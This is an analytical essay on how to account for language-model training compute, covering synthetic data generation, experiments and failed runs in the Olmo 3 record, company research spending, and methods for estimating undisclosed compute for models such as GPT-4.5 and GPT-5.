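
A developer can train any number of models on one corpus, and the way an analyst divides the generation compute among them can change the result more than the choice of generator does. SYNTH's developers divide the 6,145 hours of generation equally among four models, or 1,536 hours each. Their 600-million-parameter model took 843 hours to pretrain, so its ratio of generation to pretraining is 1.8. Assigning all 6,145 hours to that model would raise the ratio to 7.3.

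Counting generation can also reverse a comparison. The developers trained two otherwise identical models on human-written text, which took 941 and 1,015 hours of pretraining. The SYNTH model took fewer pretraining hours than either, but adding its quarter share of generation brings its total to 2,379 hours, the most of the three.

Four K2-Horizon models trained on the same 22-trillion-token corpus. With the earlier estimate of 1.45e23 FLOP for generation, their ratios to pretraining would be:

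| Model | Whole corpus charged to each | Equal quarters | In proportion to pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 billion parameters | 29% | 7% | 2.3% |
| 36 billion, about 4.7 billion active | 24% | 6% | 2.3% |
| 7 billion | 16% | 4% | 2.3% |
| 32 billion | 3.4% | 0.9% | 2.3% |

Each model's production total should include all the compute used to generate the shared corpus, because someone reproducing even the smallest model from scratch would need all the text it trained on. Dividing that compute among the models has the awkward effect of lowering a model's r whenever the developer trains another model on the same data. A developer's total compute should include the corpus only once, just as it does a shared base model.

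### Public and purchased data

When a developer uses a public synthetic corpus, someone else has already supplied the compute to generate it. KORMo's pretraining data includes 1 trillion tokens from NVIDIA's synthetic collection, out of about 3.5 trillion. With a 12-billion-parameter generator and a model of about 11 billion parameters, generating those tokens takes roughly 10 percent as much compute as pretraining. As with a base model from another developer, that compute counts towards the model's total but not towards an estimate of how much compute KORMo's developers had access to.

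Counting synthetic data generated by others can make a large difference even for a developer that generates most of its own. If the K2 Team used all 4 trillion of the synthetic web tokens it took from NVIDIA, including them would raise the generation compute for its flagship from 7 to about 11 percent of pretraining compute.

Compute is harder to count for data bought through a closed model's service, because the buyer knows the price and usually the number of tokens but not the size of the model. SYNTH used 81,264 calls to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which returned 133 million tokens. Google has not published the model's size, but if it has 100 billion active parameters, generating those tokens took about 2.7e19 FLOP, or 1.4 percent of the 1.9e21 FLOP calculated for the corpus. The figure would be higher if the token count leaves out Gemini's hidden reasoning.

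The price of the calls gives a second estimate. At $10 per million output tokens, they would have cost about $1,300, enough to rent an H100 for 670 hours at $2 an hour. At 5 percent utilisation, that would be 1.2e20 FLOP, or 6 percent of the corpus's compute. This is probably too high, since the price normally includes a profit. Both estimates suggest that leaving Gemini out of the count made little difference for SYNTH, where Gemini wrote only the examples for training the generators.

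The omission would matter much more if a closed model generated the corpus itself. Generating 3 trillion tokens with a model that has 100 billion active parameters would take 6e23 FLOP, about a fifth of the pretraining compute in the earlier example. If a developer bought those tokens, none of that compute would appear in its chip-hours, so a comparison based on chip-hours would make it seem more efficient than a rival that generated the same text on its own chips. A comparison of budgets should include the fee, while a total of the FLOP used to produce a model should include an estimate of the seller's compute and state the assumed size of the seller's model.

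## Counting experiments and failed runs

Developers run many trial versions of a model before the final training run and publish very little about them. The compute used in those trials can't be calculated from the finished model, because its size and token count don't depend on how many versions the developer tried. The figures have to come from the developer's own records, or from company accounts that give the total cost of all its research computation.

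### The record for Olmo 3

The fullest public record covers the Olmo 3 family. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) add up the chip-hours and energy that went into the family's 7- and 32-billion-parameter models. Each size comes in a reasoning version, Think, and a version that answers directly, Instruct. Morrison also worked on the models.

The developers trained on a cluster of H100 chips in Texas and logged each chip's power draw more than once a second. Morrison and colleagues multiply the chips' energy by 1.74 to account for the rest of the servers and the network, then by 1.2 for cooling and other overheads. The total is about 2.1 times what the chips alone consumed.

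| | Hours | Data-centre energy |
|---|---|---|
| Final runs | 1.49 million on H100s | 1.9 GWh |
| Development | 6.85 million on H100s | 8.3 GWh |
| Data generation | 4.87 million on half-chips of AMD's MI250X | 2.0 GWh |

Development took 82.2 percent of the H100 hours, or 4.6 hours for every hour of final training. By energy, its share was 80.9 percent.

The hours for data generation aren't directly comparable with the others, because the developers generated the data on Frontier, a US government supercomputer with slower processors. Each of its MI250X chips consists of two processors, which Morrison and colleagues count separately. AMD rates the whole chip at 383 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so one processor has about a fifth of an H100's peak speed. At that rate, the 4.87 million hours of data generation equal about 0.94 million H100-hours. Compared with the final runs, data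 generation took more than three times as many hours and about the same energy, but less than two thirds as much peak computing capacity.

With this conversion, an analyst can calculate the family's r in H100-hours for three of the possible totals. The final pretraining runs, including mid-training and context extension, took 1.35 million hours. For the final runs alone, r is 0.10. Adding data generation raises it to 0.8, and adding development raises it to 5.9.

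Experiments were a larger share of some stages than of others:

| Stage | Final runs (hours) | Development (hours) | Development's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1,285,000 | 2,790,000 | 68.5% |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 62,000 | 2,419,000 | 97.5% |
| SFT | 21,000 | 278,000 | 92.9% |
| Preference training | 2,000 | 65,000 | 97.1% |
| RL, training chips | 36,000 | 467,000 | 92.9% |
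| RL, rollout chips | 80,000 | 830,000 | 91.3% |

Pretraining has the lowest share of experiments and failed runs because its final runs were so long. It accounts for 86 percent of final-run hours but only 49 percent of all H100 hours. RL rises from 8 percent of final-run hours to 17 percent of the total. Mid-training and data mixing rise the most, from 4 to 30 percent, so someone who looked only at the final runs would see little of the cluster's second-largest use.

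Individual data-mixing experiments are small. Ettinger and colleagues compared mixtures of text by training 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each. One such run takes 6e20 FLOP, or about 420 H100-hours at 40 percent utilisation, which is less than a thousandth of the compute used to pretrain the 32-billion-parameter model. The hours recorded for mid-training and data mixing would have been enough for more than 5,000 of these runs, although some of the real experiments used larger models.

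A compute count also needs a rule for separating final runs from experiments. Ettinger and colleagues did four SFT runs on the 32-billion-parameter model, each taking about 9,000 chip-hours, and merged two of the results. Morrison and colleagues list two SFT runs as final, apparently the merged pair, which leaves the other two as development runs. Counting both merged runs as final is sensible, since someone reproducing the release would need both. Under the same rule, a developer that kept only the best of four runs of the same size would report half as many final hours for the same total compute.

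Some entries don't match the training settings. The RL hours for the 32B Think model equal 17.8 days on its 224 chips, but the original run took about 5 days and the extension for Olmo 3.1 took another 21, so the entry fits neither release. For the 7B Think model, the record lists equal hours for rollout and training chips, although Ettinger and colleagues report using 56 rollout chips and 16 training chips. If the training hours are right, the rollout chips used about 12,000 more hours than recorded. Correcting this would add less than 1 percent to the hours for the final runs and hardly change the overall shares.

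The totals also exclude work on other companies' machines. Ettinger and colleagues used OpenAI's models to write some of the mid-training data and to prepare coding problems for RL, and those calls would appear in OpenAI's chip-hours. The record also doesn't separate failed runs from successful experiments, so there is no way to tell how much of the 6.85 million hours produced a useful result. Crashes and restarts during a final run are included in that run's hours, while a run the developers abandoned counts as development.

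### Why development's share grew

Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025) studied an earlier generation of the same institute's models in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*. They counted 813 development runs, which took 680,000 chip-hours and 459 MWh, compared with 913 MWh for final training. From these figures, they reported that development had about 50 percent of the impact of training.

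The 2026 paper describes this as a rise from 50 to 82 percent of total compute, but the two percentages have different denominators. The 50 percent figure is development compute divided by final training compute, while the 82 percent figure is development compute divided by the sum of both.

| | 2025 study | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Development's share of energy | 33% | 81% |
| Development's share of chip-hours | 41% | 82% |
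| Development ÷ final runs, by energy | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| Development ÷ final runs, by chip-hours | 0.7 | 4.6 |

Counted consistently, development compute grew much faster than the published comparison suggests. Its ratio to final training compute rose by a factor of between six and nine.

Part of the rise in development's share of energy may come from how runs were classified. In 2025, Morrison and colleagues counted six unreleased models, trained for internal experiments, as final runs. Counting them as development would raise development's share from 33 to 40 percent. Even with that change, the share would have doubled by the time of Olmo 3.

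Morrison, Smith and Strubell attribute the increase to the larger number of training stages. They argue that a pretraining-only pipeline needs one main cycle of experiments, while theirs needs at least six because each stage has its own settings and data. The stage figures support only part of this explanation. SFT, preference training and RL together account for 24 percent of development hours, but without them development would still take 79 percent of the remaining hours. Development's share of pretraining hours is 68.5 percent, well above its share of the whole earlier project.

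Most of the growth therefore came from experiments on the base model and its data, so a developer that skipped RL could still have a very large development total. RL was not the main reason for the increase up to Olmo 3, though they may well be right that its share will rise as rollouts get longer and models use more tools.

Slow software can also increase chip-hours. Early in the project, one pass through the RL data took 14 days on 72 chips. After Ettinger and colleagues changed how their system batched rollouts and updated weights, a pass took 7 days on 40 chips, which is 72 percent fewer chip-hours. If the early experiments had used the later software, they would have done the same arithmetic in fewer chip-hours, and the development total would have been smaller.

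### One RL run in three units

Post-training for the 32B Think model is far smaller relative to its base when measured in FLOP than in chip-hours. Its preference training and RL took 96,561 chip-hours, about 9 percent as many as its shared base, which Morrison and colleagues define to include the first SFT stage. Counting that SFT as post-training instead raises the figure to 10 percent.

The model trained on about 18.7 billion tokens during RL. Ettinger and colleagues dropped the penalty for drifting from a reference model, so the cost is 8 operations per parameter per token:

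**8 × 32e9 × 18.7e9 ≈ 4.8e21 FLOP**

Pretraining on 5.5 trillion tokens took 1.06e24 FLOP, so RL added 0.45 percent to that compute. Morrison and colleagues list the pretraining run as 6 trillion tokens, but Ettinger and colleagues explain that they stopped training the larger model at 5.5 trillion. Using 6 trillion would lower RL's addition to 0.42 percent.

| Unit | RL ÷ pretraining | Generation's share of RL |
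|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 9.1% | 71% |
| Data-centre energy | 6.9% | 88% |
| FLOP | 0.45% | 25% |

Discarded rollouts can't account for a twentyfold difference between RL's share of hours and its share of FLOP. The developers removed groups of rollouts with identical scores, so the model generated more tokens than it trained on. If it generated three tokens for every one used, RL's share of FLOP would be 0.7 percent. It would have had to generate nearly 80 tokens for every one used to bring that share to 9 percent.

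The difference arises because the chips did little arithmetic during RL and were mostly busy reading weights. Dividing FLOP by chip-hours gives an average of 28 percent of peak speed for pretraining, including interruptions, and 1.4 percent for RL. The rollout chips averaged about 0.5 percent if the system used every rollout. Ettinger and colleagues found a similar pattern in a test on older chips, where generation used 1 percent of the arithmetic capacity but 43 percent of the memory bandwidth.

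The training chips averaged about 4 percent utilization because they spent much of their time waiting for rollouts. In one typical run, training took 125 seconds of a 1,000-second step. The developers had little reason to speed up training, since the next batch of rollouts would not have been ready. They suspect they also divided the model inefficiently among the training chips.

An analyst who assumed that RL ran at a third of pretraining's utilisation would convert the 9.1 percent of chip-hours into 3 percent of FLOP, nearly seven times the true share. Olmo 3 is a single case with software built by a small team, and large companies probably get higher utilisation. But its utilisation was measured, which is a reason to use a wide range when converting another developer's RL hours.

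The energy figure is less certain than the other two. The energy listed for rollout chips works out to 600 watts per chip for all four models, while training chips range from about 130 to 220 watts. Morrison and colleagues call the 600 watts an estimate, and it appears to be one value applied to every rollout chip. At half that power, generation would still account for 78 percent of RL's energy.

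Comparisons between models also depend on the unit. Post-training the 32B Think model from the shared base took 17 times as much energy and 14 times as many chip-hours as post-training 32B Instruct. Its RL processed 33 times as many training tokens.

The same correction applies to development. RL took 17 percent of all H100 hours, but it would account for only 1 or 2 percent of the FLOP if its experiments ran at the same utilisation as the final RL run and other work ran at roughly 50 to 100 percent of pretraining's utilisation. Development's share would fall from 82 percent to 70 percent if experiments averaged half the utilisation of the final runs, and to 54 percent if they averaged a quarter. Debugging, failed jobs and gaps between runs are more likely to lower the average than small model size, because Ettinger and colleagues report 43 percent utilisation for pretraining the 7-billion-parameter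 model and 41 percent for the larger one.

### Research spending at three companies

No large company has published a record as detailed as Olmo 3's, but some have disclosed what they spent on research computing. An Epoch AI article, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), compares that spending with the estimated cost of released models at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The Chinese companies disclosed their figures when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

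| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute spending | about $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Period of spending | 2024 | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| Models counted | released April 2024 to March 2025 | released in 2025 | released October 2024 to September 2025 |
| Share for final runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. Epoch AI also excludes "derisking runs", which are trials that prepare for a large run, from OpenAI's final runs. They would count as development in the Olmo 3 record too.

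Denain and Wu estimate the cost of the final runs at MiniMax and Z.ai mainly from FLOP figures in Epoch AI's database. They convert each figure to H800-hours with an assumed utilisation, then multiply by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Because utilisation and price are uncertain, they repeat the calculation 50,000 times with different values and report the median. In each repetition, they use the same price and utilisation for all the models, reasoning that both depend mostly on the market and the period.

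Each set of models starts and ends one quarter after the spending it is compared with, to allow for the delay between spending and release. If the true delay is longer, the models should be compared with earlier spending, which was probably lower, and the share for final runs would be higher. For a company whose research spending doubles in a year, moving the spending window back another quarter would raise the share by about a fifth.

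MiniMax's result depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. MiniMax had not disclosed enough for a precise estimate, so Denain and Wu give a range of $5 million to $51 million, with a median of $18 million. They describe this as about 40 percent of MiniMax's training compute for the year. But 22.6 percent of $141 million is $32 million, and $18 million is more than half of that. This mismatch may be partly because medians from a simulation don't add up exactly. Denain and Wu defend the estimate by pointing out that Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue.

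Without the Hailuo models, the median share falls to 12.2 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 6.4 to 23.5 percent. This understates the share for MiniMax's other models, because it removes the cost of training Hailuo but keeps all the research spending on it. If everything else were fixed at its median, varying Hailuo 02 alone across its range would move MiniMax's share from about 16 to 48 percent.

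The article also gives two ranges for RL utilisation, 5 to 20 percent in the main text and 1 to 10 percent in the appendix, which describes the simulation in more detail. The simulation uses a logarithmic scale, on which the midpoints are 10 and 3.2 percent, so a given amount of RL would cost about three times as much under the appendix's range. Olmo 3's 1.4 percent is within the appendix's range and well below the main text's.

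This choice matters more when RL makes up a larger share of the compute. If RL made up 5 percent of the FLOP in a company's final runs, switching from the main text's range to the appendix's would raise the estimated cost of those runs by about a quarter. At 20 percent, the cost would rise by nearly 80 percent. The choice is unimportant for MiniMax's M1, because the company's published cost for the RL run was only 0.4 percent of its research compute spending. Z.ai has published no such figure, and the database entry for its GLM-4.6 seems to cover only pretraining, so the 12.3 percent figure may leave out some RL.

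The spending totals also have problems. Z.ai's total includes fees to outside computing services but not hardware that it owns or leases, so its true research spending was higher and the share for final runs was lower. Epoch AI notes elsewhere that OpenAI's 2024 figure consisted of two separate amounts, $3 billion for "compute to train models" and $1 billion for "research compute amortization". These add up to $4 billion rather than $5 billion, which would raise the share for final runs from 9.6 to 12 percent.

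Morrison and colleagues treat the company estimates as independent support for their own. Final runs took 17.8 percent of Olmo 3's H100 hours, which is within the 9.6 to 22.6 percent that Denain and Wu estimated for the companies. Spending and chip-hours are reasonably comparable, because a rented chip costs the same however efficiently it runs. But the company totals include synthetic data, which Olmo 3's 17.8 percent excludes. When data generation is included, final runs account for 16 percent of Olmo 3's energy use, which is still within the range.

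The agreement is good evidence that final runs are usually a minority of research spending, but weaker evidence about their share of FLOP. Denain and Wu say that experiments probably achieve lower utilisation than final runs, so a company that spends 10 percent of its budget on final runs may use more than 10 percent of its FLOP on them. Morrison and colleagues make the same observation but conclude that the gap would be even larger in FLOP. This appears to be a mistake, since lower utilisation means that each hour of experiments involves less computation.

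### Whether followers need fewer experiments

A company trying to catch up can learn from one that is ahead by reading published methods, hiring researchers, training on a leading model's outputs, or focusing on an approach it knows has worked. If this lets it skip experiments, it should spend a larger share of its research compute on final runs than a leader does. Denain and Wu test this prediction on the three companies they study.

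MiniMax seems to fit the prediction, with more than twice OpenAI's share. There is also evidence that it learned directly from a competitor, since Anthropic accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. Denain and Wu cite this accusation as consistent with the prediction. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and they conclude that three uncertain figures can't settle the question.

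Two adjustments together remove MiniMax's lead. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers its share to 12.2 percent, almost the same as Z.ai's 12.3 percent, and using the lower total for OpenAI puts OpenAI's share at 12 percent. Both adjustments are debatable, and the first biases MiniMax's share downwards.

The Allen Institute, the fourth case, was behind the leading companies, drew on published RL methods and trained on outputs from Alibaba's Qwen models, yet final runs took only 18 percent of its H100 hours. This may be partly because a research institute that publishes its methods has reasons to run experiments that a company would skip. Even so, all three followers spent several times as much on other research computing as on final runs.

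The share is also a poor measure of how much copying saves. Learning from a leader can reduce the compute needed for both experiments and the final run, and if both fall by half, the share stays the same. Ettinger and colleagues report that Olmo 3 Think came close to the similarly sized Qwen 3 with about a sixth as many training tokens. Training on other models' outputs probably helped. A follower may also need a minimum number of experiments to make a new recipe work on its own chips and data, however small its final run. MiniMax and Z.ai together spent $357 million on research compute, less than a tenth of the $4.1 billion that Epoch AI cites for training models at Anthropic, so the cost of those experiments would take up more of their budgets.

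Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines more direct evidence of copying. After DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts protein structures, academics built a close substitute within seven months from limited public information. The substitute was somewhat less accurate, and the article estimates that training it took 1.4e21 FLOP, about half as much as AlphaFold 2. Several companies also released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. These cases show that followers can reproduce a result quickly, but the compute estimates cover only final training, so we can't tell from them how many experiments the followers avoided.

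Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for having a tenth of the leaders' compute. Leaders can copy followers too, especially those that publish their weights and methods. A follower that learns about a breakthrough on the day of its release still needs time to work out the details and train a model, while the leader continues to improve. Epoch AI expects training on a leader's outputs to help more, and guesses that it could reduce the compute needed for broadly similar capabilities several times over.

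Followers therefore plausibly need fewer experiments to reach a result that someone else has already achieved. The spending figures do not confirm this or measure the saving, but they are evidence against the stronger claim that a follower can put nearly all its research compute into final runs. How any saving affects the gap between open-weight and closed models depends on whether the comparison is of budgets or of finished models.

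### Which experiments belong to one model

An experiment can be assigned to one model if the developer would not have run it without that model. Ettinger and colleagues' four SFT runs on the 32-billion-parameter model can be assigned to 32B Think and 32B Instruct together, but not to Think alone, because both models build on the merged result. A search for the best preference-training settings for 32B Think would belong to that model alone, as would an abandoned first attempt at its final RL run.

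Most of Olmo 3's development fails the test. The developers worked out the recipe on the smaller models and reused the 7B model's RL data mixture for the larger one because they lacked the time and compute to repeat the work. Cancelling any one release would have eliminated few of those experiments, so their compute counts toward the whole model family.

Any division of the development compute among the models is arbitrary. The final run for 32B Think, including its shared base, took 1.22 million chip-hours. Dividing all 6.85 million development chip-hours equally among the four main models would bring its total to 2.9 million, or 2.4 times the final run. Assigning them all to 32B Think, as the flagship, would bring it to 8.1 million, or 6.6 times the final run.

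Unlike the compute used to generate a shared corpus, the compute used for experiments shouldn't be counted in full for each model, because someone who has the finished recipe can reproduce a model without repeating them. A developer without the recipe would need most of the experiments to produce even one model. Analysts should therefore report development compute as one figure for the model family, alongside separate totals for the final runs.

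Some experiments contribute to more than one model family. To design the tests that guided Olmo 3's development, Ettinger and colleagues reused 25 small models trained for a study of the previous generation, OLMo 2. Their improvements to RL software will also save compute on later models. Counting the small models' training only toward OLMo 2 slightly understates the compute behind Olmo 3, but counting it toward both would include it twice in the institute's total.

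Almost all development in a company's accounts is shared in this way. OpenAI's research spending in 2024 paid for work on released models, models it later dropped and ideas it may not use for years. Dividing the $5 billion by the cost of the final runs gives a ratio of about 10. Multiplying GPT-4.5's training compute by 10 would not give the compute needed to develop it, because the ratio describes a year of the company's research and GPT-4.5 was only one product of that research.

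## Estimating compute that is not disclosed

For most recent closed models, outsiders have to estimate pretraining compute as well as r, usually from a few facts that the developer or journalists have published. The table lists five methods, starting with the one that needs the fewest guesses.

| Method | What it needs | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|
| Counting tokens from a partial report | Active parameters and the tokens in each stage | The report leaves out a stage or the length of rollouts |
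| Chips × time × utilisation | Number and type of chips, duration, number format | The chips were partly idle, or used another format |
| Scaling from a stated ratio | A figure for the earlier model, and what the ratio covers | Any error in the earlier figure carries over |
| Dividing company spending | Spending, the share for final runs, the price of a chip-hour | Many models share one budget |
| Bounding by hardware | The size of the developer's chip fleet | The limit is far above the true figure |

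### Counting tokens and chips

Counting comes first because it doesn't require a guess at utilisation, but one missing number can still change the estimate greatly. Suppose an analyst knows only that Beam has 23.4 billion active parameters and that its post-training generated 100 million rollouts. At 8N FLOP per token, RL took 1.9e23 FLOP if the rollouts averaged 10,000 tokens and 1.9e24 if they averaged 100,000.

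For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, there is more evidence about the chips than about the model. Epoch AI estimates that the cluster had 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, and that the run lasted 90 to 165 days. Multiplying the geometric means of those ranges gives about 185 million chip-hours. At 30 to 50 percent utilisation, that is roughly 2.6e26 FLOP.

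The method is less reliable when the number format is unknown. Epoch AI gives the example of MedBERT, a medical language model trained for a week on a single chip. Its developers didn't state the number format or whether they used the chip's faster matrix units, so the compute estimate has a fourfold uncertainty even though the chip and training time are known.

Converting a compute estimate into tokens is a useful check. Epoch AI's table lists 4.9e24 FLOP for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B and labels the entry "confident". With 5.1 billion active parameters, that is enough compute to pretrain on 160 trillion tokens, nearly five times as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. OpenAI may have trained a small model for an unusually long time, RL may account for much of the total, or the estimate may be too high.

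### Ratios, budgets and fleets

An estimate made from a stated ratio depends on the accuracy of the figure it multiplies. Inflection said it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40 percent of the compute of GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates GPT-4 at 2.1e25 FLOP, so the ratio gives 8.4e24. Epoch AI lists 1.0e25 instead, because Inflection had reported that much for the previous model and the new one scored higher. That is a reasonable guess, but it assumes the better model didn't use less compute. The higher figure also moves the model from below the European threshold to exactly on it.

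Spending figures are easiest to use when they cover one model. Willison (2025) quotes the writer Ethan Mollick, who said Anthropic told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars and was not a 1e26 FLOP model. At $2 per H100-hour and 40 percent utilisation, $30 million pays for 2.1e25 FLOP and $50 million for 3.6e25. Epoch AI used the same comments to estimate a range of 1.1e25 to 1.0e26 FLOP. It is unclear whether Anthropic's cost figure includes post-training.

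Estimating a model's compute from a company's whole budget requires two more guesses: how much went to final runs, and how much of that went to the model in question. If OpenAI put 10 percent of its projected $9 billion of research compute in 2025 into final runs, as it did in 2024, and a quarter of that went to GPT-5, the model's share would be $225 million. That would buy about 113 million H100-hours at $2 each, which would yield 1.6e26 FLOP at 40 percent utilisation but only 5e25 at the 12.5 percent calculated earlier for an RL run. The estimate is therefore uncertain by a factor of about three even if both guesses about the budget are right.

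The size of a developer's chip fleet limits how much compute it could have used for a training run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an estimate by Epoch AI's Josh You that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 1e27 FLOP would need at least 200,000. Josh You thought that tying up around half the fleet for three months would have been irresponsible, since OpenAI also needed chips for its users and for experiments. This is good evidence against a 1e27 FLOP run in early 2025, but it doesn't help determine whether a run used 5e25 or 1e26 FLOP.

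Fleet estimates are also uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) calculates OpenAI's fleet from the electrical power that OpenAI disclosed, and checks the result against the company's cloud spending. The two methods give 1.74 million and 1.64 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, and 384,000 and 506,000 for the end of 2024. The main input for Anthropic, its power figure, comes from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors. According to the memo, Anthropic had about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic's reported cloud spending for 2025 was only 42 percent of OpenAI's.

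These estimates define an H100-equivalent by 8-bit speed, which is twice the 16-bit speed. An analyst who multiplies the number of H100-equivalents in a fleet by the peak 8-bit speed has to halve the result for a model trained in 16-bit arithmetic.

### Why benchmark scores can't supply the missing compute

When a developer publishes almost nothing, Epoch AI sometimes infers compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve of score against compute using models whose compute is known, then finds the compute at which the curve reaches the undisclosed model's score. It takes the median across benchmarks as its estimate. In a test on models with known compute, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent range of 1.1 to 5.0.

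Such an estimate can help analysts judge whether a model is likely to have crossed a legal threshold. They can't use it to study how capability depends on compute, because it already assumes a relationship between the two. If they plotted the model's scores against its inferred compute, the model would fall near the fitted curve however much compute its developer had used. Epoch AI therefore tells analysts in its documentation to exclude these entries from such studies, and it marks them in a field of its database.

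The same problem affects comparisons of efficiency. If a developer found a way to reach a given score with a fifth of the usual compute, the method would still estimate the usual amount, and the comparison would miss the improvement. Something similar happened in Epoch AI's test, where DeepSeek-V2's scores implied 4.6e24 FLOP but the model had used 1.0e24.

Epoch AI doesn't apply the method to reasoning models, whose scores also depend on how long they reason. Its *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that new post-training methods let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute, so a curve fitted to older models could overstate a reasoning model's compute nearly tenfold.

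Removing the entries marked as inferred may not be enough, because other estimates can build on them. Epoch AI inferred from benchmarks that Claude 3.5 Sonnet used 3.6e25 FLOP. It then started from that model's likely compute when estimating that Claude Opus 4 used 5e25 to 2e26 FLOP. To find such dependencies, an analyst has to trace each estimate back to its first input.

### The estimate for GPT-5

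OpenAI has not published GPT-5's size or the number of tokens it was trained on. In its original estimate of GPT-5's training compute, Epoch AI reportedly assumed that RL took between 10 and 200 percent as much compute as pretraining, and arrived at a median total of about 5e25 FLOP. The midpoint of the RL range on a logarithmic scale is 45 percent, which implies about 3.5e25 FLOP for pretraining. Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 58 trillion tokens would take that much compute.

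Both ends of the RL range are plausible. Epoch AI illustrates the savings from reasoning methods with a $20 million base model that, after $2 million of post-training, matches a $200 million base model with the same post-training. The cheaper model's r is 0.1, the bottom of the range. Epoch AI also cites an estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months. At that pace, a developer whose r was 0.01 in late 2024 would have reached 1, the top of the range, about eight months later, shortly before GPT-5's release in August 2025.

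The wide RL range is the main source of uncertainty in r, but the pretraining estimate probably adds more uncertainty to total compute. Suppose an outsider knows GPT-5's active parameters and training tokens each to within a factor of 2. If the two errors are independent, the product of parameters and tokens is known to within a factor of about 2.7. The table combines that range with the assumed values for RL.

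| GPT-5's total FLOP | Pretraining 1.3e25 | Pretraining 3.5e25 | Pretraining 9.3e25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.1 | 1.4e25 | 3.9e25 | 1.0e26 |
| r = 0.45 | 1.9e25 | 5.1e25 | 1.4e26 |
| r = 2 | 3.9e25 | 1.1e26 | 2.8e26 |

Varying the pretraining estimate changes the total by a factor of seven, while varying r changes it by a factor of 2.7. RL would be the larger source of uncertainty only if an outsider knew pretraining compute to within a factor of about 1.7.

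Epoch AI's database later listed 6.6e25 FLOP, with no derivation beside it. This is about a third higher than the earlier estimate, a small difference compared with the uncertainty in either. Epoch AI labels the later value "speculative", which allows for an error of a factor of 31 in either direction (2.1e24 to 2.0e27 FLOP). Other evidence rules out much of that range. The lower end is a tenth of the estimate for GPT-4, and the upper end would have occupied OpenAI's entire end-2024 fleet for about five months, assuming 16-bit arithmetic and 40 percent utilisation.

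Epoch AI's conclusion that GPT-5's final training run very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5's is more reliable than the compute estimate for either model. Even if r is 2, the middle pretraining estimate gives 1.1e26 FLOP for GPT-5, well below the 2.6e26 calculated from GPT-4.5's chips. But Epoch AI's list of models above 1e25 FLOP puts GPT-4.5 at only 6.4e25, a figure apparently inferred from benchmarks. Comparing that figure with the database's 6.6e25 for GPT-5 would wrongly suggest that compute rose slightly. If experiments are also counted, Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably used more compute than GPT-4.5.

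### Closed models of 2026

Outsiders can use Cursor's stated ratios to make rough compute estimates for Composer 2.5 and Grok 4.5, but they can set only an upper limit for most other closed models of 2026.

For OpenAI, 1.74 million H100-equivalents would perform 1.1e28 8-bit FLOP in 90 days at 40 percent utilisation. For Anthropic, the latest evidence is its spending, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That would buy about 1.4e28 FLOP at $2 per H100-equivalent hour and the same utilisation.

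Both limits include the chips that serve users and run experiments. If a developer used a tenth of either limit for one final run, that run would have taken a little over 1e27 FLOP. That is a plausible size for a 2026 flagship, but the one-tenth share is a guess. GPT-5 would have used about 6 percent of the 16-bit computation that OpenAI's end-2024 fleet could do in 90 days, so assuming a tenth would have overestimated GPT-5's compute by about 80 percent.

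### Carrying the uncertainty forward

Multiplying all the low values together, and then all the high ones, gives too wide a range. For GPT-4.5, this method gives 9e25 to 7e26 FLOP, but cluster size, duration and utilisation are unlikely to all be at the low end of their ranges, or all at the high end.

If the errors are independent, the analyst can combine them on a logarithmic scale. The cluster size is known to within a factor of 1.58 of its middle value, the duration to within 1.35 and the utilisation to within 1.29. Squaring the logarithms of these factors, adding them, taking the square root and converting back gives a combined factor of 1.83. The range becomes 1.4e26 to 4.7e26. If the utilisation range runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile, as the ranges for Epoch AI's inputs do, then so does this one.

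If a developer trained two models on the same chips at the same unknown utilisation, a wrong assumption about utilisation skews both compute estimates by the same factor. The error cancels when an analyst divides one estimate by the other, but not when the analyst adds them. Denain and Wu's simulation allows for this by using a shared price and utilisation.

Total compute is pretraining compute × (1 + r), so estimating it also requires a range for r. Entering a missing r as zero treats the model as having had no post-training. It also understates the compute of developers that don't publish their RL compute relative to those that do. The values below are for the final run, in FLOP, and rest partly on judgement.

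| Model | Evidence | Low r | Middle r | High r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Epoch AI's assumed range for OpenAI's early reasoning models | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | Epoch AI's assumed range | 0.1 | 0.45 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | "Pretraining scale", with no unit | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | More than 10 percent of pretraining "cost" | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Composer 2.5 | 85 percent of compute, including continued pretraining | 1.4 | 3.3 | 5.7 |
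| GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7 | Nothing specific to the model | 0.05 | 0.4 | 3 |

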